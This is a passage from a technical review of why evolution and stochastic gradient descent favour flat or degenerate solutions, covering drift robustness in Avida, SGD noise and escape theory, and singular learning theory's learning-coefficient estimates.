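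The arrival of the frequent depends on limited time. In a large population, free fitness may favour the rare, fit phenotype, but the population may never find it. The effect is also stronger in one respect than the one free fitness describes, because discovery time depends on the number of genotypes rather than on its logarithm.

How much the effect matters in nature is still in dispute. *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional objection that a fitter phenotype spreads exponentially, so differences in fitness should swamp differences in how often mutations arise. This is a good argument when both phenotypes are already present, but selection can't favor a phenotype that has never appeared. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the frequencies of RNA shapes in nature closely match those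 in a random sample of sequences, with no allowance for selection. This supports the idea that the number of sequences producing a shape matters. It does not show that arrival times are the cause, because under the Sella-Hirsh distribution the frequencies would also be proportional to the number of sequences if most of these shapes were about equally fit.

### Robustness to drift

Small populations can also lose fitness gains, because genetic drift undoes gains made in many small steps. LaBar and Adami therefore proposed that small populations would settle on fitness peaks where few of the possible mutations are slightly harmful. They called these peaks drift-robust.

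Their mathematical model has a higher peak that takes n small improvements to reach, and a peak lower by ε that takes a single large one. Falling off the lower peak requires a severely harmful mutation, which selection removes even from fairly small populations. The population prefers the lower peak when it has fewer individuals than

1 + (n − 1) ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

where κ is the probability that a mutation is beneficial divided by the average size of the benefit. With n = 2, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the critical size is 231, almost the same as in the phenotype example. The calculation is nearly identical, except that the factor of 100 comes from how easily mutation leads to and from each peak, rather than from the number of genotypes. With n = 5, the critical size rises to about 920.

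LaBar and Adami then used Avida to evolve 100 populations of 100 digital organisms and 100 populations of 10,000 for 100,000 generations. They took the most common genotype from each population and tested all its single mutations. The table gives the median share of each kind of mutation.

| Effect of mutation | Populations of 100 | Populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 26% |
| Fitness loss below 5% | 11% | 31% |
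| Fitness loss of 5% or more, not lethal | 8% | 5% |
| Lethal | 33% | 37% |

To test for drift robustness directly, LaBar and Adami let each genotype evolve in populations of only 50 for 1,000 generations. Genotypes that had evolved in small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, compared with 6% for those from large populations. The small populations had evolved lower fitness, but their genotypes still had fewer slightly harmful mutations than genotypes of equal fitness from large populations. This suggests that they weren't just lower down on the same kind of peak.

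In another experiment, the researchers let small populations evolve without harmful mutations. These populations became as fit as the large ones, and their genotypes lost a median of 5% in the drift test. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which small populations end up on drift-robust peaks because they cannot stay on the others. Unlike survival of the flattest, this mechanism does not require robust genotypes to outcompete fragile ones.

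In the mathematical model, the drift-robust peak is nearly the opposite of flat, because every step away from it is severely harmful. The Avida genotypes are harder to classify. Genotypes from small populations had a larger share of mutations that were strongly harmful but not lethal, though they also had more neutral mutations and slightly fewer lethal ones. Their mutants had an average fitness of 0.61 relative to the unmutated genotype, the same as for genotypes from large populations. The small-population genotypes were therefore flatter when measured by the share of neutral mutations, but not when measured by the average harm from a mutation.

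David Krakauer and Joshua Plotkin had earlier predicted that small populations would evolve towards flatter peaks. LaBar and Adami attribute their disagreement with this prediction to the landscapes, since all harmful mutations in the earlier model had small effects. In that model, a small population could keep its fitness only where the landscape was very flat. If steep peaks are also available, a small population can keep its fitness on those instead, because selection removes severely harmful mutants before they can take over.

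## Why does stochastic gradient descent tend to reach flat minima?

A network in training is a single point that moves partly at random, like a population in which mutation is rare. The population's size alone determines how strongly chance affects it, but the strength and direction of the noise in SGD depend on the network's position in weight space.

In 2017 Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that large mini-batches, which give less noisy gradients, tended to lead to sharper minima and sometimes to worse performance on new data, as *Curvature-guided anisotropic noise injection for robust multimodal data processing* recounts. Researchers then suspected that gradient noise favours flat minima. Theorists have since proposed several mechanisms with different assumptions, one of which requires no noise.

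### Steep valleys are unstable

Take a single weight x with loss ½λx², so that λ is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. The slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is below 2, x shrinks towards zero. If ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where

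λ < 2/η

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, the distance to the minimum shrinks by 10% per step. At 21, it grows by 10% per step, so after 50 steps it is more than 100 times as large. In a network, the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Training often runs right up to this limit. Huang and Deng describe what happens in full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step and so has no noise. The largest eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, and then it stays there, a regime known as the edge of stability. To see why the weights don't simply fly off, consider a valley whose steepness varies along its length:

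L(x, y) = ½ λ(y) x²

Here y is the position along the valley floor, and the loss is zero everywhere on the floor. The slope in the y direction is ½λ′(y)x², where λ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes along the valley. This slope is zero on the floor, but if x swings from side to side, every step also moves y towards lower curvature. In a valley that is too steep, the swings grow, and the push along the valley grows with the square of their size, until the weights reach a stretch wide enough for the swings to die down.

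The noise in SGD makes the limit on curvature stricter. Suppose the loss on each of two training examples is lowest at x = 0, with curvature 0 for one and 30 for the other. The average curvature is 15, so full-batch descent with η = 0.1 multiplies x by −0.5 at each step and converges to 0. SGD, picking one example at random, multiplies x by either 1 or −2, so x never gets closer to 0 and eventually diverges. If both examples had curvature 15, SGD would converge too.

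Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The Alignment Property of SGD Noise*, proved a general stability limit for networks that can fit all their data and are trained with squared error. A minimum can be stable under SGD only if the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues is at most a constant times √B/η, where B is the batch size. Smaller batches and larger learning rates therefore rule out more minima. Because the limit applies to all the eigenvalues together, many moderately steep directions can make a minimum unstable even if none would alone. The limit is consistent with Huang and Deng's report that mini-batch training typically stabilises at a lower sharpness than full-batch training with the same learning rate.

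However, stability can only rule out minima that are too sharp. If the limit on curvature is 20, stability doesn't explain why SGD would end at a curvature of 5 rather than 15.

### The shape of the noise

Below the stability limit, the effect of noise depends on how it is spread over the directions of weight space. Return to a single weight with curvature λ, and add a random error with mean zero and variance c to the slope at each step. The step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ and adds noise of variance η²c. Once the spread of x has settled, its variance v satisfies

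v = (1 − ηλ)² v + η²c, so v = ηc / (λ(2 − ηλ))

Well below the stability limit, the weight's variance around the minimum, v, is about ηc/(2λ). The average rise in loss is ½λv, or about ηc/4. This doesn't depend on the curvature λ, because a steeper valley keeps the weight closer to the minimum but raises the loss more at any given distance.

If the noise has the same variance c in all d directions, the total is

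average excess loss ≈ ηcd/4

which depends on the number of directions but not on how steep they are. If the noise is instead proportional to the curvature, with c = kλ, then the weights spread equally far in steep and slack directions, and the total is

average excess loss ≈ (ηk/4) tr(H)

For example, two valleys might have 1,000 directions each, with curvature 1 throughout the first and 4 throughout the second. With η = 0.1, equal noise (c = 0.01) raises the average loss by 0.25 in both valleys, while noise proportional to curvature (k = 0.01) raises it by 0.25 in the flatter valley and by 1 in the steeper one.

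Equal noise can still favour flat valleys, but for a different reason. It leads to a Boltzmann distribution, in which a wide valley gets more probability than an equally deep narrow one because it takes up more of the parameter space, much as a phenotype with many genotypes is favoured in a small population. If one valley has a quarter of the curvature of another along one direction, and they are otherwise the same, it is twice as wide in that direction and gets twice the probability.

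Gradient noise should be larger in directions where the loss curves more sharply. With squared error, the slope of the loss on one example is the network's error on it times the sensitivity of the output to each weight. Near a good fit, each entry of the Hessian H is approximately the product of the output's sensitivities to two weights, averaged over examples. An example on which the output is very sensitive to a weight therefore adds to both the curvature and the noise in that direction. If the errors are random, with variance σ² on every example, the noise covariance is about σ²H/B, where B is the batch size.

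In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) argue for the same proportionality in classification. In a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits, they found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the Hessian and those of the noise covariance. Huang and Deng warn that the approximation behind this argument can be poor in practice.

### Drift along the valley floor

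A network with more weights than data points usually has a connected set of weight settings with zero training loss. In the valley model, this set is the valley floor. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) that noise in the labels can move a network along this floor. In label-noise SGD, each step adds a new random error, either +σ or −σ, to the correct labels in the mini-batch.

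The noise keeps x swinging across the valley with variance ηk/2, where k = σ²/B. The slope along the valley is ½λ′(y)x², so on average each step changes y by

−(η²k/4) λ′(y)

This is gradient descent on the average excess loss, (ηk/4)λ(y), even though the algorithm never computes a curvature. The valley walls keep reversing movement in x, but movement in y accumulates because nothing reverses it.

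Each step along the floor is proportional to η², so the network needs on the order of 1/η² steps to move a substantial distance. The proof by Blanc and colleagues covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move by about η^0.4. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 1,600 of the 10,000 steps needed. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps in the limit of small learning rates, and to noise of any shape.

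Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, allowed larger learning rates. They proved that label-noise SGD comes close to a point where the slope of

L + (ησ²/B) R

is nearly zero. R is a penalty to which each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian contributes −ln(1 − ηλ/2)/(2η). For small learning rates this is λ/4, which makes R a quarter of the trace, as in the valley model. For larger ones, the penalty falls more heavily on the steepest directions. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes 3.5 instead of 2.5, and an eigenvalue of 19, just below the stability limit, contributes 15 instead of 4.75. The proof assumes a smooth network that starts close to zero training loss. It also doesn't guarantee the flattest solution of all, since the slope can vanish elsewhere.

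The larger problem is that ordinary SGD adds no noise to the labels. If a network fits every example exactly, the gradient of the loss is zero on every mini-batch and training stops. Damian and colleagues note that if mini-batch SGD starts at a poor solution with zero training error, it stays there.

In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) compared several kinds of noise near the zero-loss set. The drift takes about 1/(ησ²) steps with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and about 1/(η²σ²) steps with label noise, where σ² is now the variance of the injected noise. For η = 0.01 and σ² = 0.1, that is about 1,000 steps with dropout and 100,000 with label noise. Mini-batch noise alone produced no drift on either time scale.

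So if the drift starts only once the training loss is zero, it cannot explain how ordinary SGD finds flat minima. It could matter for data that a network can't fit exactly, such as text in which several next words are plausible, because the remaining errors then act somewhat like label noise. If the network can fit the data exactly, mini-batch noise has to push SGD toward flat minima before the loss reaches zero.

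### Escape over barriers

Noise might also carry a network out of one valley and into another. Xie and colleagues modelled this with a theory that Hendrik Kramers developed in 1940 for particles crossing an energy barrier. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the average time to leave a valley is

τ = (2π/|λ_b|) exp[ (2BΔL/η) (s/λ_a + (1 − s)/|λ_b|) ]

Here ΔL is the height of the barrier, λ_a is the curvature at the bottom of the valley along the escape route, and λ_b is the curvature at the top of the pass. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the route. Time is the number of steps multiplied by η.

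If B = 50, η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.01, s = ½ and |λ_b| = 1, the network stays in a valley with λ_a = 0.5 about 1,800 times as long as in one with λ_a = 2. With equal noise in all directions, it would stay only twice as long in the flatter valley.

Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially, while noise of equal size in every direction favours them only polynomially. The contrast is fair for a single direction. But with equal noise, a flatter minimum's advantage multiplies over every direction in which it is flatter, so in a large network the advantage could also be enormous.

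The formula may also explain Keskar's result. In the example, doubling the batch size raises the ratio from 1,800 to about 3 million, so large batches should favour flat minima even more strongly in the very long run. But leaving the sharp valley also takes about 1,800 times as long, so a large-batch run of realistic length would stay in the valley where it first landed.

To test the formula, Xie and colleagues placed small networks, with two layers of width 10, in a valley and counted the steps each took to leave it. They used four datasets, repeated each escape 100 times, and varied the learning rate, batch size and sharpness, the last by rescaling the weights. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with all three as predicted. This supports the formula for leaving a given valley, but it doesn't show that a complete training run ends in a flat one.

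The theory assumes that the valley is quadratic, that the noise is small compared with the barrier, and that the weights spread out inside the valley long before they leave it. Huang and Deng describe work by Mori and colleagues that changes the escape-rate formula when the loss is squared error. In that case, the noise is weaker where the loss is lower, so the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss and varies with the learning rate as a power law, not exponentially.

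Low-loss paths often connect separately trained networks, so there may also be fewer barriers than this explanation implies. Li and colleagues point out that when the learning rate η is small, the number of steps needed to cross a barrier should grow exponentially with 1/η. In experiments, however, small learning rates can give equally good solutions if training runs for longer. Barrier crossing is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

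### Measuring the noise in a trained network

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, measured how SGD moves once the loss has nearly stopped falling. Their main network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and learned to classify MNIST digits. They tracked the 2,500 weights between these layers over ten passes through the data and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weights varied most. They measured flatness along each direction as the width of the range over which the weights could move before the loss grew by a factor of e, about 2.7.

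The weights varied most in the steepest directions. The variance fell with roughly the fourth power of the width, so a direction twice as wide had about a sixteenth of the variance. A physical system at a uniform temperature would vary most in the flattest directions. According to the formula for v, equal noise should produce more variance in flat directions, and noise proportional to curvature should produce the same variance in all directions.

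Feng and Tu attribute the difference to the weak pull towards the minimum when the loss is low. The weights had no time to settle, so their variance reflected the strength of the noise, which is greater in steep directions. Their theory predicts only the second power of the width, not the fourth. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-Flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* argues that the difference violates no physical principle, because the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution whose energy function differs from the loss.

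This experiment supports the claim that SGD noise is strongest where the landscape is steep. But it describes movement around a solution SGD had already found, so it can't show whether flatness influenced which solution SGD reached.

### Switching off the noise

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this more directly. They trained a network on MNIST with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05, and saved copies of it during training. They then continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without noise, each copy moved down within the valley it was already in, which showed which valley SGD occupied when that copy was saved. They measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues.

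On average over 20 runs, branches that left SGD later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. Branches that left before a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, could end at quite different solutions. Those that left after it all misclassified nearly the same test images, which suggests that SGD had stopped moving between valleys. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than when the network first classified all its training data correctly. This fits Shalova and colleagues' finding that mini-batch noise has little effect on a network once it fits its data.

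The team then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same starting weights. Stronger noise delayed freezing, with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, and led to flatter solutions on average.

Yang and colleagues found that this can be consistent with the escape formula, in which more noise weakens the long-run preference for the flatter valley. In their simplified model, which has two valleys of equal depth, more noise does weaken the preference at any given stage of training. But barriers grow and valleys widen as training proceeds, so the preference strengthens, and a noisier network still moves between valleys later, when the preference is stronger. Both valleys are stable, so the effect doesn't depend on the 2/η limit.

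The branching design gives better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished networks, because the branches share a history and differ in when the noise stops. However, flatness also rose during the noiseless stretches. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this rise to weight size shifting between layers, which changes the curvature without changing what the network computes, and they argue that this shift affected all branches similarly. The main experiments used one small network on an easy task, with additional results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

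### When SGD prefers sharper minima

The theories of drift and escape both rely on noise that follows the curvature. That assumption fails when some outputs have noisier labels than others, which is why SGD can prefer sharper solutions in the model of Xu and colleagues. They start from the result that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

L + (η/4) × (average squared length of the mini-batch gradient)

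Among equally good minima, only the second term matters. For squared error, the average squared gradient is the sum of each output's sensitivity to the weights multiplied by the noise in that output's labels. The trace of the Hessian is the same sum without the noise factor.

Suppose one solution has sensitivities of 5 and 5 for its two outputs, and another has 1 and 20. The traces are 10 and 21, so the first solution is flatter. If both outputs have a noise variance of 1, the noise-weighted sums are also 10 and 21, and SGD should favor the first solution. If the noise variances are 10 and 0.1, the weighted sums are 50.5 and 12, and SGD should favor the second solution even though it is sharper, because its sensitivity is low where the labels are noisy and high only where they are clean.

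In a solvable model with two outputs, a very deep network ends with about 25 times the smallest possible trace if the noise in one output has 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in the other.

Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer. More uneven label noise led to sharper solutions, though the effect levelled off at extreme values, which they attribute to limited training time. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch descent stopped the sharpening, so mini-batch noise was causing it. The theory covers only small learning rates, and they suggest that very large ones might suppress the effect.

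They also conjecture that language models are a natural case of uneven noise. A word like "the" is often easy to predict, while nouns and verbs are much harder, so training on text might push a transformer towards sharper solutions.

### Adam and language models

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar method rather than plain SGD. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so it takes smaller steps for weights with noisy gradients. A rough calculation shows how this could change the preference for flat minima. Assume that each weight is its own direction of curvature and that the noise variance is kλ. Adam then replaces η by η/√(kλ), and the excess loss in that direction becomes η√(kλ)/4. The total excess loss now depends on the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues instead of the trace. A direction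 with curvature 100 contributes ten times as much as one with curvature 1, compared with a hundred times as much under SGD.

By this calculation, Adam still favours flat minima, but it penalises a few very steep directions less than SGD does. Xie and colleagues similarly report from related work that SGD favours flat minima significantly more than Adam does. The calculation leaves out Adam's momentum and relies on the assumption about noise that Xu and colleagues showed can fail. Huang and Deng list a full theory of this kind for large modern models as an open problem, so results from small networks trained with SGD are weak evidence about how flat a language model's minimum is.

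### Does reaching a flat minimum help a network generalise?

Keskar's result linked sharper minima to worse performance on new data. Later experiments support the finding about sharpness better than the one about performance. In the study by Yang and colleagues, noise clearly changed the flatness of the final network, but test accuracy varied only weakly. The best accuracy among the 20 runs did improve with stronger noise, which they attribute to the wider range of solutions that noisy training reaches. Test loss rose again late in training while accuracy stayed level, because the loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

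A correlation between flatness and generalisation can also arise from a common cause. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* analysed small networks with a single input. As the number of neurons per data point grows, the network has more redundant ways to fit the data, so more Hessian eigenvalues are zero. Gradient descent also spreads the fit across more neurons, and the fitted curve becomes smoother. Larger networks in this model therefore reach flatter minima and predict new points better.

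Flatness does help in some models. Li and colleagues studied a linear model that must find the few relevant inputs among many, with each coefficient written as a difference of two squares. A low Hessian trace then means a small weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours solutions where most coefficients are zero. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, label-noise SGD needs on the order of 100 examples, while noiseless gradient descent from large starting weights needs on the order of 10,000. The drift towards flatness helps because the true answer has few nonzero coefficients, and it would offer no such advantage if all 10,000 inputs mattered equally.

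## Why does Bayesian learning favour degenerate solutions?

The Bayesian posterior assigns probability to every setting of the weights, so a region with many good settings has more total probability than an equally good region with few. A solution is degenerate if the weights can move away from it in some direction without raising the loss, or while raising it more slowly than quadratically. Degenerate solutions therefore have more good settings around them, which gives their regions more posterior probability.

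### Fit and volume

In this section, the loss L(w) of a network with weights w is the average of −log p over the data, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If the data points are independent, the network assigns n of them a joint probability of exp(−nL(w)). A Bayesian learner also needs a prior, φ(w), which spreads probability over the weights before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. The posterior weight of a region, before normalising, is

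Z = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

over all the weights in the region, and its Bayesian free energy is F = −log Z. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. A difference of 1 in free energy corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

To separate fit from volume, let w* be the best setting in the region and call L(w) − L(w*) the excess loss of w. Settings whose excess loss is far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, while those far below 1/n contribute almost as much as w*. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume of settings with an excess loss below 1/n. As data accumulate, 1/n falls, so this volume shrinks. If two regions have the same lowest loss, the one whose volume shrinks more slowly eventually has the larger integral.

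### The learning coefficient

For a single weight w with excess loss w², the loss is within a tolerance ε of its minimum when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). Cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2.

The exponent of ε is the learning coefficient, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Its symbol in the literature is λ, which no longer stands for an eigenvalue in this section. At a non-degenerate minimum with d weights, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to ε^(1/2). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the learning coefficient is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient.

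Degenerate minima can have more complicated shapes. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loss w₁²w₂⁴ in two weights, which is zero along two crossing lines. Its learning coefficient is 1/4, compared with 1 for a two-dimensional bowl.

Sumio Watanabe developed the general theory, called singular learning theory. A model is singular if different weights can give the same predictions, or if some small changes of the weights have no first-order effect on the predictions. Neural networks usually have both properties. For a broad class of smooth models, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε shrinks as

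V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is a rational number and m is a whole number, often 1. Setting ε = 1/n gives Watanabe's expansion of the free energy:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

Curvature affects only the constant term in the free energy. At a non-degenerate minimum, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian. Reducing the curvature fourfold in ten directions therefore lowers the free energy by 10 × ½ × ln 4, or 6.9, regardless of the amount of data. Lowering the learning coefficient by 10 lowers the free energy by 115 with 100,000 data points, and by more as data accumulate.

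The coefficient can also be understood in terms of description length, the idea behind Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat minima. Lau and colleagues show that, once the tolerance is small, halving it requires about λ more bits to specify the weights, or 500,000 bits for a non-degenerate minimum with a million weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that a code based on these volumes can transmit n data points with an overhead of about λ log n compared with the best possible code.

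### A contest between two regions

Suppose region A has a loss lower by 0.001 and a learning coefficient of 30, while region B has a coefficient of 20. If the constants are equal and m = 1 in both, the difference in free energy is

F(A) − F(B) = −0.001n + 10 ln n

B is preferred while this is positive.

| Data points | F(A) − F(B) | B's volume advantage per data point | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
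| 1,000 | 68 | 0.069 | B |
| 10,000 | 82 | 0.0092 | B |
| 100,000 | 15 | 0.0012 | B |
| 117,000 | about 0 | 0.0010 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | −862 | 0.00014 | A |

B's total advantage from volume keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of n, so its advantage per data point shrinks. A's advantage from fit stays at 0.001 per data point and eventually outweighs B's. The switch is abrupt. At 112,000 data points the odds are about 70 to 1 for B, and at 122,000 they are about 130 to 1 for A. If both regions had the same loss, no amount of data would reverse the preference for B.

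The posterior can favour a region that predicts worse. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. If we apply this within each region, A's larger coefficient adds an extra 10/n to its expected loss. After 10,000 data points, this is smaller than A's 0.001 advantage in fit, so A would predict better. The posterior still favours B until about 117,000 data points, because B built up a large lead while data were scarce.

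The constants also affect when the switch happens. If region A's constant were 20 lower, for instance because the prior put more weight there, the switch would come at about 95,000 data points.

### A phase transition in a small network

Researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory on a network small enough that some learning coefficients can be calculated exactly. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and in many solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon.

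One solution, a pentagon, leaves out one of the six features and has loss 0.0687 and coefficient 7. Another, a hexagon, represents all six and has loss 0.0482 and coefficient 8.5. The hexagon's coefficient is higher by 3/2 because it fixes three more parameters: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and an associated bias.

The free energy formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior with a standard sampling algorithm, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. The agreement is good for a formula that is strictly valid only as the number of data points goes to infinity. Below about 400 data points, they could not classify the samples reliably, and terms the formula treats as constant can affect the outcome.

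### When the network grows with the data

Watanabe's expansion keeps the network fixed while the data increase. In practice, developers often enlarge both. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, studied this case by holding the ratio of data points to weights, α, constant. Leaving out the prior, their free energy per data point is

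loss − s/α, where s = −½ × (average log eigenvalue of the Hessian)

Here s measures the width of the minimum, and 1/α acts as the temperature. Width still matters as the dataset grows, because the number of weights grows with it and each weight adds to the volume term. Zhang and colleagues mention image recognition, with around 10 million examples and 100 million weights, so 1/α is 10. If one minimum's curvatures are 1% lower on average, its s is about 0.005 higher, and it can be favoured even if its loss is 0.05 higher.

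In both theories, fit competes with volume, but they differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Zhang and colleagues take a limit that is realistic for large networks, in which a preference for wide minima can persist even with enormous datasets. But their formula fails at degenerate minima, where at least one eigenvalue is zero and the logarithm is therefore infinite. They acknowledge that this can happen in networks with more weights than data, and suggest counting only the large positive eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues call the derivation an incorrect use of the Laplace approximation, which replaces each minimum with a quadratic bowl. Watanabe's theory handles the geometry of degenerate minima correctly, but usually takes a different limit.

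### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient for most networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables, but a network can have millions of weights.

Lau and colleagues therefore introduced an estimator for the local learning coefficient, which describes how volume shrinks near one trained network, w*. It relies on a simple property of the volume law. Suppose we sample weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss), where β sets how strongly the data confine the samples. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average excess loss of the samples is then λ/(nβ), so

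λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

If small random movements barely raise the loss, the coefficient is low.

The researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a mini-batch, pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise of equal strength in every direction. Unlike in SGD, the experimenter chooses the strength of this added noise.

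Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearities. Theorists have derived exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates were accurate in networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even among networks with almost zero training loss. This fits the evidence that noisier SGD reaches flatter solutions. But the true coefficients of ResNet18 are unknown, so they compared its estimates only with one another.

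*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) made the test on linear networks stricter. The earlier comparison used the lowest coefficient among all optimal weights, which is only a lower bound for a particular trained network. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed weights whose own coefficients they could calculate, and compared five sampling methods. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical optimal weights but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was near zero, a significant fraction of its runs broke down. Versions that adapt the step to each weight worked over a wider range of step sizes, but overestimated the coefficient at typical weights.

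They also explain why the usual proofs that sampling converges don't apply. Those proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two layers the gradient grows as the cube of distance. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the estimator to reinforcement learning, adds that the estimator probably has a bias that depends on the step size and doesn't vanish with longer sampling.

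### Measurements in language models

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient in Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared it with how coarsely the weights could be rounded before the loss rose by 0.5. By the volume law, a network with a lower coefficient should tolerate coarser rounding. Over a range of training checkpoints, the number of rounding levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

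This is useful evidence because rounding and SGLD disturb a network in quite different ways. But the fit is less impressive than it looks, because both quantities generally rise during training, and any other quantity that rises steadily could also correlate well with the rounding limit. The fits also exclude some checkpoints.

The absolute values are harder to believe, because the estimates are in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the method's serious problems, along with gaps in the theory of SGLD and the sensitivity of the estimates to β.

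The theory recommends β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million data points, but Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 to keep the sampling stable. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at that setting means that the sampled networks' average loss was 3.3 higher than the trained network's. That is more than six times the rise allowed in the rounding test, and far from the limit of small excess loss that defines the coefficient. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that Watanabe's theorem also allows β to be a fixed multiple of 1/log n. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy at a setting this far from the recommended one.

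Experimenters also have to tune the sampler for each network. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), some runs diverged during calibration on small transformers. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across experiments. Bad tuning may be hard to notice. When Hitchcock and Hoogland measured single components of a four-layer language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values, while one adaptive version failed visibly when its steps were too large.

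The estimates are therefore more reliable for comparing checkpoints of one model under the same settings than for comparing different models. We can't put them into the free energy formula to predict which solution a language model's posterior would prefer.

### Does SGD sample from the posterior?

Bayes' rule favours degenerate solutions, but developers don't train networks by Bayes' rule. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) sets out conditions under which SGD would give the same result. Equal noise produces a Boltzmann distribution whose temperature depends on the strength of the noise. At a temperature of 1, this distribution is the posterior. At higher temperatures, volume matters more relative to fit, which is consistent with ResNet18's lower coefficients under noisier training.

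Huang and Deng caution that SGD need not settle into such a distribution, because real gradient noise is uneven. SGD may also get stuck in one valley before it samples the others in the right proportions.

When Chen and colleagues trained their toy network with SGD, the loss stayed level near the same polygon solutions that dominate the posterior, then dropped suddenly as the network moved to another. The estimated coefficient rose with each drop in loss, just as the posterior moves to more complex solutions as data accumulate. But SGD trained on the same 1,000 examples throughout, so the change came with more steps rather than more data. Chen and colleagues also never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has a higher posterior probability at that sample size. They suggest that this move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

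They propose that every transition in training has a matching Bayesian transition, while some Bayesian transitions never occur in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. The estimator gave negative values at some highly degenerate solutions, which a true coefficient cannot have, but it still ranked the solutions correctly.

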